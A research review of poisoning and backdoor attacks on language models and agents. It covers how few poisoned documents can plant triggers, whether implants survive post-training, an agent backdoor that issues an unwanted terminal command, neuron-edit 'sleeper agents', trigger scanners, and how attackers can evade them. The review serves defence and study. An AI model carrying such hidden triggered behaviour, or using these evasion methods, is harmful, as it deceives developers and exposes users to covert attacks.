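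Clarke and colleagues found the strongest effect when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, while unrelated instructions weakened the backdoor. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a similar experiment with old-fashioned bird names, one model adopted a nineteenth-century manner in 77.3% of its answers to the trigger name after training on 600 poisoned examples and many clean ones, but in only 7.7% after training on a dataset of the same size with 100 poisoned examples. These results qualify the finding that clean data hardly matter, because the kind of clean data can affect whether a given number of poisoned examples works. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could also miss the danger.

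The count is less likely to decide the outcome when there is no trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random corruption raises a model's perplexity on ordinary text. They found that

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. If a were 1.5, for example, spreading the same poison through twenty times as much data would make the damage about 89 times smaller. A likely reason for the difference is that clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it provides no evidence against the planted association. General corruption competes with clean text on the same inputs.

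Other 2026 experiments leave the question open because they change the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data together. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that planted public comments shifted a 65-million-parameter base model's preference towards a chosen answer by 3.0 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. Hu and colleagues planted harmful agent behaviour, mostly at a rate of 0.1%, and trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. At that rate, the training data contained about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents.

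### From 13 billion parameters to "any model"

Reports of the experiment often left out its limits. According to TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?*, so little data can disrupt models regardless of their size. Souly and colleagues used similar wording in an announcement of the paper, "regardless of model size or training data volume". Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that a few malicious files can teach a model to behave in harmful ways when triggered.

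The experiment tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, none trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter, so it does not show that 250 documents can poison every model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or applies to more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training. The pretraining experiments taught models to produce gibberish or switch languages, which are harmless behaviours and easy to learn. Only the fine-tuning experiments made a model comply with harmful requests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The poisoned models also wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

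The experiment does not show that the backdoor is permanent. Clean training weakened the backdoor in Pythia, and a short simulation of safety training almost removed it. None of the 72 models went through full post-training.

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because larger datasets offer more places to insert the same small number of documents. This assumes that the number needed stays constant beyond 13 billion parameters and that developers do not filter larger datasets more strictly. Anthropic adds that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting documents into the training data than by the number of documents. For example, an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

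Getting poisoned documents into training data may not be very difficult. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That would exceed even the older requirement of 0.1%. The 250-document result therefore matters most for attackers who control only a few hundred pages, because they seemed harmless when poisoning was assumed to require a fixed percentage of the dataset.

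## A pretraining implant that survives later training

None of the models in the 250-document experiment went through full post-training, so it remained unclear whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would still work in a finished product. An attacker who publishes poisoned web pages does not control this later training and has never seen the data it uses. Two experiments from 2024 seemed to have opposite results on whether a backdoor survives post-training.

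### Two answers from 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then gave the models ordinary safety training on clean data. The backdoors survived, and were more persistent in larger models. However, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out that the earlier team poisoned the models after pretraining, in a separate fine-tuning stage with a large amount of malicious data. It is unclear whether a real attacker could get access at that stage. The result shows that safety training may not remove a backdoor that is already strong. It doesn't show that someone could create one that strong by publishing text on the web.

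Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents were example chats in the formats of other developers' models, because an outside attacker would not know the target model's format. They then fine-tuned each model on helpful and safe responses and trained it on preferences with DPO. They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models.

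| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of responses to prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe responses |
| Preferring a certain product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |

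Three of the four behaviours persisted, meaning that Zhang and colleagues could still measure a difference between poisoned and clean models. The gibberish output persisted even when they poisoned only 0.001% of the data, about a million tokens. They conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the jailbreak backdoor, unlike the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

That conclusion may be too simple, because the trigger still changed the models' responses to harmful requests, which often degenerated into incoherent text. A safety classifier is unlikely to rate incoherent text as unsafe, so the measured rate could stay flat even if part of the backdoor remained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request.

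The payload probably also affects whether a backdoor survives. Safety training uses the same kinds of harmful requests that the jailbreak backdoor has to work on, but without the trigger. To keep the backdoor, the model would have to treat the trigger as an exception to what it is learning. Post-training doesn't work as directly against producing gibberish after a trigger or repeating a prompt.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

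In October 2026, Hu and colleagues, including three researchers from the 2024 pretraining experiment, tested a payload that safety training doesn't directly oppose. Their models are agents that respond to plain-language requests with terminal commands, and the payload is an unwanted command.

The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, were poisoned. All later training data was clean. Fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal tasks and half general instructions, plus about 15,000 safety examples. DPO used about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe responses, and reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks with checkable results. They trained each combination of model size, trigger and type of poison three times with different random seeds.

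They compared two triggers. One is a fixed string of unusual characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, as in a prompt injection. The other is any file path that contains a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything once the agent is in use. A user at the company sets off the backdoor by making a normal request, and becomes its victim. With a jailbreak backdoor, by contrast, the person who types the trigger wants the payload.

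### Stating a rule or showing examples

Both types of poison teach the model to associate the trigger with the unwanted command. In the demonstrations, which follow the 2024 design, a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the command. The declarations present the association as a fact in ordinary prose, much as technical documentation would, with no dialogue or chat format.

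After all stages of training, the declarations were far more effective on the largest model. The rates below are pass@32, which counts a success if at least one of 32 responses contains the unwanted command.

| Trigger | Example dialogues | Rule stated in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 3.2% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.0% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the dialogues teach a pattern of response, which clean dialogues in post-training can easily overwrite. Prose would teach something more like general knowledge. A model that has read in an encyclopedia that Canberra is the capital of Australia can use that fact in a chat, even though the encyclopedia contains no chats. Later training on chats need not erase it.

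The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. One set of documents was also more varied than the other, which could account for part of the gap. And the dialogues had hardly any effect at any stage, so the models may never have learned the association well, leaving post-training little to overwrite. Dialogues can be enough for a simpler payload, since the gibberish backdoor of 2024 was planted with them and persisted.

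The 2024 jailbreak backdoor may therefore have failed partly because its documents were dialogues, not only because safety training counteracted it. Hu and colleagues did not plant a jailbreak, so we cannot tell from their results how much each factor mattered.

### One response or thirty-two

The full results for the declarations show how much the success rate depends on model size, the trigger and the number of responses. All figures, including pass@1 (the success rate for a single response), are for the finished agents.

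| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32, average | Pass@32, range over three runs | Pass@1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
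| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |

Hu and colleagues consider pass@32 the right measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for a file path an agent handles every day. For a rare string on a web page the agent reads once, pass@1 is closer to the risk, and it is 1.8% on the largest model.

Like the ordinary trigger, the rare string works much better on some prompts than on others. On the largest model, it had a substantial effect on about one prompt in ten and no visible effect on the rest. The prompts that produced the command at least once did so about 17% of the time on average, which is pass@1 divided by pass@32 (1.8/10.5).

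The researchers counted a response as a success if it contained the command. They did not score whether a computer ran the command, but a language model checked a sample and judged that well over 90% of the commands would work as written.

### What the controls establish

Three controls support the claim that the poison caused the behaviour. Clean models, which went through the same training without poison, never produced the unwanted command, even when the prompt contained a trigger. The finished poisoned agents never produced it on 300 ordinary terminal tasks. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string test prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses.

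The poisoned models were also about as capable as the clean ones, so a developer who ran only capability tests would see no sign of a backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all training stages, the declaration-based agents gave exactly the expected command on 11.5% of terminal tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. They got the first word of the command right on 67.2% of tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent.

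The controls are less complete for the ordinary trigger, whose test prompts are all requests to set something up on a computer. For the rare string, the researchers used other terminal tasks and excluded requests to download or install software, because these could produce the payload without the trigger. The unwanted command is therefore a more natural response in the ordinary-trigger test, so some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers.

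The paper also reports no test in which a poisoned agent receives the same setup requests with a different company's name in the path, so near-trigger accuracy is unknown. The agents might respond to the company's name, or more broadly to setup requests that contain a file path. Hu and colleagues showed that the models had not simply memorised the poisoned paths, since pass@32 after fine-tuning was 92.0% with new paths and 92.2% with paths from the poisoned documents, but all of these paths contained the name. If the agents respond more broadly than intended, the backdoor would affect more users, and a developer would be more likely to discover it.

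### Why the behaviour appears after fine-tuning

The backdoor is usually weak right after pretraining and becomes much stronger during fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data are clean. These are the average pass@32 rates for declarations at each stage.

| Model and trigger | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, ordinary | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
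| 1.7 billion, ordinary | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion, rare | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

A base model has not yet learned the chat format in which the test presents each request, and it rarely responds with any command. Fine-tuning teaches it to write commands, and the association from pretraining can then affect which command it writes.

Suppose a base model responds to requests with a command 2% of the time, and when the trigger is present, half of these commands are the unwanted one. The measured success rate per response is 1%. If fine-tuning on clean data raises the share of responses with a command to 98% and leaves the association between the trigger and the unwanted command unchanged, the success rate rises to 49%. The backdoor succeeds more often only because the model has learned to respond with commands, which the payload requires.

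The pattern varies between models. Among the three 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger, the highest success rate directly after pretraining was 85.0% and the lowest was 1.3%, but all three were above 80% after fine-tuning. A low success rate in a base model is therefore weak evidence that its training data were clean, and a developer has to test for this kind of backdoor again once the model can use tools.

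Preference training and reinforcement learning changed the rates only slightly, as we would expect if the training data never contain the trigger. Reinforcement learning can discourage a response only if the model produces it. The agents wrote roughly 32,000 responses at this stage (200 tasks, 16 responses each, ten times over), but without the trigger they almost never produce the unwanted command, so there was practically nothing to penalise.

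Training an agent specifically not to run unsafe commands might weaken the backdoor more. The preference pairs in this experiment came from conversations about harmful requests, so the agent learned little from them about which commands are dangerous.

### Do larger models keep a backdoor better?

All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text with the same number of poisoned tokens, so the comparison isolates size better than if the dataset grew with the model. The evidence for an effect of size is fairly strong with the ordinary trigger, where the weakest 4-billion-parameter run (87.9%) did better than the strongest 1.7-billion-parameter run (83.5%). With the rare string, the averages rise with size but the ranges overlap. Hu and colleagues think larger models are better at retaining an association that appears rarely in the training data.

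One additional run does not fit this pattern. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8% with the rare string, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of poisoned documents reached 0.8%. The smaller model also scored higher than all three runs of the same size that received about ten times as many poisoned documents. Each of these extra results comes from a single run, so chance may explain them, but they show that chance or the amount of clean text can outweigh the effect of size.

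Earlier experiments also give mixed evidence on the effect of model size. *Sleeper Agents* found more persistence in larger models, but Zhang and colleagues found a clear increase with size only for attacks that make the model repeat its prompt. Souly and colleagues found that models of very different sizes needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents to learn to produce gibberish. The effect of size may depend on the payload. Gibberish requires no skill, so even a small model can learn it fully, while writing a particular command in response to an unfamiliar request requires more skill.

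Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, because success was still rising at 4 billion parameters. That is a long extrapolation from three small models. Commercial developers also do more post-training, and many now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses higher-quality text. The researchers acknowledge that this stage's effect on a backdoor is unknown. How many poisoned documents an attacker would need is also uncertain. Poisoning 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset would take 10 billion tokens, a hundred times as many as in this experiment.

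### How little poison is enough

To see how much poison the attack requires, the researchers reduced the amount in the 4-billion-parameter model, using declarations and the rare string. Each row shows a single run.

| Share of data poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Documents | Pass@32 after all stages | Pass@1 after all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
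| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the command appeared with the trigger for about 14 of 1,000 prompts, and in roughly 22 of 32,000 responses. It never appeared for the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real but very small. The command appeared slightly more often than with twenty times as much poison, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance.

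The paper's abstract makes this result look stronger than it is. In one sentence, it reports a success rate of about 92% at 0.1% poisoning and a success rate that stays positive at 0.0005%. But the 92% is for the ordinary trigger, and the researchers tested the lower poisoning rate with the rare string, whose success rate started at 20% in that run. With the ordinary trigger, 2,500 documents had no effect on the finished 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter agents, and the researchers did not try that number on the largest model. The smallest amount of poison that works for the ordinary trigger, the more dangerous of the two, is therefore unknown.

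The 500,000 tokens are close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents that made models of up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish, but the results differ greatly. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 of their own much shorter documents, which total about 50,000 tokens, and all five runs ended at zero. The near-constant document count for gibberish therefore does not apply to this payload after full post-training, although the count for an unwanted command could still be constant but higher. Pallakonda and colleagues likewise needed at least 750 examples to plant a harmful agent action through fine-tuning, where each example has a more direct effect.

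### Filtering the data or checking the command

Hu and colleagues discuss defences but don't test any. They think filtering would be difficult because the declarations look like ordinary technical prose, and the version with file paths contains no rare string to search for. Zhang and colleagues expected most filters to miss their documents about products and false facts, but thought perplexity filters might catch the gibberish.

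Hu and colleagues also argue that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, but their results give some reason to doubt this. Removing 90% of those documents would reduce the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.01%, and in the 4-billion-parameter model this reduction lowered pass@32 from 20.0% to 0.8%. If that result is typical, an imperfect filter could be very useful. However, the 1.7-billion-parameter run that reached 20.8% also had only 50,000 documents, and nobody has measured the same reduction for the ordinary trigger.

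The researchers consider it more practical to check what the agent does, because no trigger can cause damage until the agent issues the unwanted command. A developer can run commands in an isolated environment, give the agent only the permissions it needs, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. This approach especially suits ordinary triggers such as file paths, since removing every path that might be a trigger would make the agent useless.

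Such checks work best when the payload is easy to recognise, as it is in this experiment, where the command is always essentially the same. Hu and colleagues did not test whether pretraining poison could make an agent adapt its payload to the situation, for example by writing subtly insecure code for whatever program it is editing. An adaptive payload would be harder to detect, though planting it may also be more difficult.

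Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers find out how long backdoors last in real products by planting harmless ones in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and testing them at the end. Developers would then measure persistence directly instead of extrapolating from small models, though only companies that train large models can do this.

### Tampering after pretraining

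In the pretraining experiments, all later training is clean. This is a sensible way to test persistence, but real developers may fine-tune on data from public collections or outside suppliers, and many start from a model that someone else trained. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November post on Microsoft's security blog, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run unwanted code.

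An attacker who poisons the model at this later point needs more access, but the backdoor has less training to survive. If the attacker poisons the last fine-tuning stage, only the customer's own training follows. That training can still weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated a fine-tuned backdoor by training on clean examples after the poisoned ones.

Tampering with a checkpoint does not require training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a hidden payload in a capable agent. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the method reuses neurons that are rarely active, and the edited agent behaves normally in standard safety tests. The trigger can be as ordinary as a change of date. The attacker must be able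 to change the stored weights, for instance through a compromised account or storage system, so models developed in-house are also at risk.

Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, agrees that the research is a reason to prepare but thinks its framing goes further than the evidence supports. ITPro also quotes the post's statement that an AI coding agent discovered most of the threat autonomously, which suggests that finding such an edit may not require much human expertise.

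Help Net Security reports advice to compare each checkpoint with its supposed base model, since a few large edits look different from the broad changes of normal fine-tuning. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor from pretraining, because the base model already contains it. Microsoft and Hu et al. both recommend restricting an agent's permissions and requiring approval for risky commands, which can limit the damage whether the backdoor was added during pretraining or later.

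## Finding and removing a planted trigger

Testing a downloaded model on ordinary prompts won't reveal a well-made backdoor, because the backdoor has no effect on them. Malware scanners won't detect it either, because they look for harmful code in a model's files. As Microsoft explains, a backdoor is a conditional instruction that the model has learned, so it consists only of ordinary weights.

A defender can't realistically find a trigger by trying every phrase. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000³, or about 3.3 × 10^13, three-token phrases. Testing a thousand phrases a second would take about a thousand years, and the defender would also have to know the trigger's length and what the payload looks like. Practical methods therefore rely on a clue that narrows the search.

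### The 2024 contest

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams searched five poisoned models for their triggers. The organisers had planted a different universal jailbreak trigger in each model through human feedback, with 25% of the training data poisoned. For each model, a team submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens meant to make responses to any request as harmful as possible. There are about 3.4 × 10^22 possible strings of five tokens alone.

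An unpoisoned reward model scored the responses, giving lower numbers to more harmful ones. A team's total was

score = Σ_j (average over requests q of r(q, response of model j to q + string_j))

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No string | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| True triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
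| First place (TML) | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Third place (Cod) | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

The winners' score was 91% of the way from the score for no string to the score for the true triggers. Mitka found one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. Scores fell quickly after that, and five of the twelve teams had totals above zero.

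The top two entries both relied on comparing the models with each other. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should move their embeddings further than those of other tokens. For each pair of models, TML measured the distance between each token's two embeddings and kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. Each model belongs to four pairs, so its trigger tokens should be on all four of those lists, while another model's trigger tokens should be on only one of them. Keeping only the tokens on all four lists left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 50 candidates, there are about 310 million five-token strings, few enough for a random search that changes one token at a time and keeps each improvement.

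A real defender would rarely have four sister models with different triggers. The teams also knew that every model had a backdoor, and the organisers had told them that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The high poisoning rate may also have helped, since Rando and Tramèr had found that 5% was enough for a working backdoor.

### A working string that nobody planted

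The contest also showed how defenders can use the same gradient search as attackers. Two of the models usually refused with nearly the same message. TML computed which tokens would make that message less likely and limited its random search to the 1,024 most promising. Cod instead searched for strings that raised the probability of harmful responses written by an earlier poisoned model. It combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates the best candidates so far, and the GCG steps produced the largest improvements.

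Such a search can return a string that works but was never planted, because the loss measures only the model's behaviour. A near copy of the real trigger can also give a low loss, as can an adversarial suffix of the kind that also works on models without a backdoor. TML's string for model 4 shared no token with the true trigger but had a more harmful effect, scoring −7.1 against −5.2. One other team's string for that model also beat the true trigger, at −6.0. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor.

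A working string shows that a model can misbehave, but not that someone tampered with it. A defender could run the same search on a clean model of the same family and check whether it finds equally strong strings. The strength of a string's effect is some evidence of tampering, since the true triggers outperformed every submitted string on four of the five models.

Recovering the exact trigger is even harder. In the earlier Trojan Detection Challenge, teams knew the target outputs and had to find the exact prompts that produced them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a recall of about 16% for gradient methods, similar to a baseline that sampled sentences at random. But a defender who only has to decide whether to use a model may not need the exact trigger.

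### Reconstructing a trigger from leaked training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's own files, with no clean reference model or further training. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples.

1. The scanner gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no request after it, and collects continuations under 510 sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
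2. It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens from the fragments by their effect on the model, and keeps the ten best.
4. It adds each of the ten to ordinary prompts and checks whether the responses change substantially.

The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts of (γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence)

where x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. A low score suggests a trigger. The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in backdoored models the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the prompt's tokens draw little on them. This is almost the reverse of what Lyu found in poisoned classifiers, where the other words' attention shifted to the trigger, so a detector built for one pattern may miss the other.

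Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. It is 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely, but only 0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. A trigger that forces a fixed output therefore lowers the entropy sharply. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal response improbable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two payloads, a fixed hostile sentence and insecure code. It detected 36 of 41 models with the hostile sentence and five of six with insecure code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In one of the insecure-code models, the string it found did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, which would be far too high for scanning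 a public collection of thousands of models.

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token picked at random from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model not to respond to partial triggers, which would raise near-trigger accuracy and make scanning harder.

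Relying on memorisation may be a bigger weakness. The researchers poisoned their models through fine-tuning and trained them until they stopped improving. A model pretrained on billions of tokens that included a few hundred poisoned pages might never reproduce those pages. The last step could also miss some payloads. To measure change, the researchers used similarity between responses to detect the fixed sentence and a program that finds security flaws to detect the insecure code, so a payload that neither measure captures could go unnoticed.

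### Reading a trigger from weight changes

In November 2026, Khilar, an independent researcher, described a method that compares the suspect model's weights with those of the base model it was fine-tuned from, without ever running the suspect model.

The test backdoor is harmless. Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. In the poisoned training examples, the question begins with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", and the model learns to agree with the user. After training, it answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly but accepts nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase.

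To respond to a particular phrase, a model needs weights that react to its tokens. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix and x_k is the activation that token k normally produces at that point, the method computes

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_k‖ over the matrices at one place in the model

A large σ(k) means that fine-tuning changed the model's treatment of that token a lot. But any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, and the raw values of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own values in clean fine-tuned models:

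z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

Suppose a common word has σ = 8.0 and a clean average of 7.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is 0.5. A trigger token with σ = 3.0, a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25 has a z of 8, although its raw value is much smaller. The method scans the early layers, takes each token's highest z, and selects the top token that consists of at least three letters. For the example above, it selected "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

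The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. A simpler version of the statistic can also flag suspicious models without identifying a trigger. At first it raised false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained at an unusually low learning rate, but it raised none after Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes.

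The defender needs the true base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it, one of them as a reference. The method cannot find a backdoor planted in pretraining, because the base model already contains it and the subtraction removes it. The tests used only one task and models with no more than about 500 million parameters. The rule that identifies a trigger token would miss a trigger made of digits or symbols.

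An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the statistic to the poisoning loss as a penalty, the method failed to identify either trigger at any penalty strength, and the backdoors still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first at some individual place in each model, so reporting several candidates might recover it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause.

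### When the trigger is a topic

The contest's triggers, Khilar's phrases and the triggers in the leakage tests are all fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) mainly considers triggers defined by meaning. One of the paper's models responds with a Voldemort quote when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, in any wording.

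Their method starts with a clean public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The score for a new prompt x is the remaining difference between the two models, added up over the layers:

score(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(x) in the trained clean model − h_l(x) in the suspect‖

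Prompts on related topics also raise the score, so a defender can get a clue even without a prompt that activates the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, using a version of the measure that compares only the directions of the activations. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.7 above it.

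In all eight backdoored models, groups related to the backdoor ranked higher than chance would explain. In the two models from the 2024 contest, the prompts that stood out were harmful requests, which suggests what the backdoor affects but does not reveal the trigger. Any two models with separate safety training also normally differ somewhat on such requests. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to locate an arbitrary string.

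The result is a ranking for a person to inspect, and it doesn't establish whether a model has a planted trigger. A defender who examines the top 5% of groups must read about 26 groups for every model, including clean ones. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so finding a clue to a trigger in an ordinary collection of prompts may be harder.

An attacker can try to evade this method by keeping the suspect model's activations close to those of the clean model. In tests on the Harry Potter backdoor, this reduced how often the trigger worked from 100% to between 13% and 48%. Evading this method made the trigger much less reliable than evading Khilar's method did, but the tests covered only one backdoor.

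| Method | What the defender needs besides the model | Triggers tested | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding comparison in the contest | Four sister models with other triggers, and a reward model | Fixed strings | Best total −33.4, true triggers −37.7 | Not measurable, since all models were poisoned |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing | Fixed strings | 41 of 47 models detected | 0 of 13 clean models |
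| Khilar | The base model and six clean fine-tuned versions | Two-word phrases | A trigger token named in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models after adjustment |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean public model and ordinary prompts | Topics, situations and fixed strings | Related prompts ranked above chance in 8 of 8 | About 5% of prompt groups at the usual threshold |

There may be no method that finds every backdoor. Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test, at least in certain kinds of network. Khilar also cites another 2026 paper, which argues that the proofs do not apply to backdoors installed by training on poisoned data, because anything a model can learn that way can also be reconstructed from its weights.

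### Removing a backdoor

A defender who has found the trigger can delete it from every prompt. Khilar compared this with editing the weights so that the early layers no longer respond to the recovered token. Across six backdoors, editing reduced the average success rate from 100% to 10%, and deleting a single recovered token reduced it to 5% with slightly better clean accuracy. The one advantage of editing is that the change stays with the model when someone else downloads it.

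Finding the right part of the model to edit is difficult. Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the weights that reveal a trigger may not be the ones that produce the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with models that switch from English to French or German. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

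If the trigger is unknown, the usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on clean data. To see why this can fail, suppose the unwanted behaviour in a simplified model has strength b·t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The slope of the loss with respect to b is proportional to t, so it is zero on every clean example and b never changes. In a real model, the same weights serve many purposes, so clean training can weaken a backdoor by accident. But after one pass over clean data, the backdoors in 17 of Khilar's models still had an average success rate of 99%.

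In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) found that the type of trigger matters. They poisoned 20% of a fine-tuning dataset to make models respond rudely, then compared several defences. One defence, clean fine-tuning, used 128 examples, few enough for a person to check.

| Trigger (Llama 2 7B) | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Removing odd words from the prompt | Mixing in a clean model's weights | Defensive poisoning |
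|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5% | 80.3% | 29.4% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 80.6% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| Writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 53.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Clean fine-tuning had little effect on the first three triggers but almost eliminated the fourth, the fluent style in which GPT-4o rewrites instructions. This is probably because ordinary instructions somewhat resemble that style, so t is not quite zero on clean data. The fine-tuning was also mild, using 128 examples, whereas Souly and colleagues nearly erased one backdoor with 100,000 clean examples.

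### Defensive poisoning

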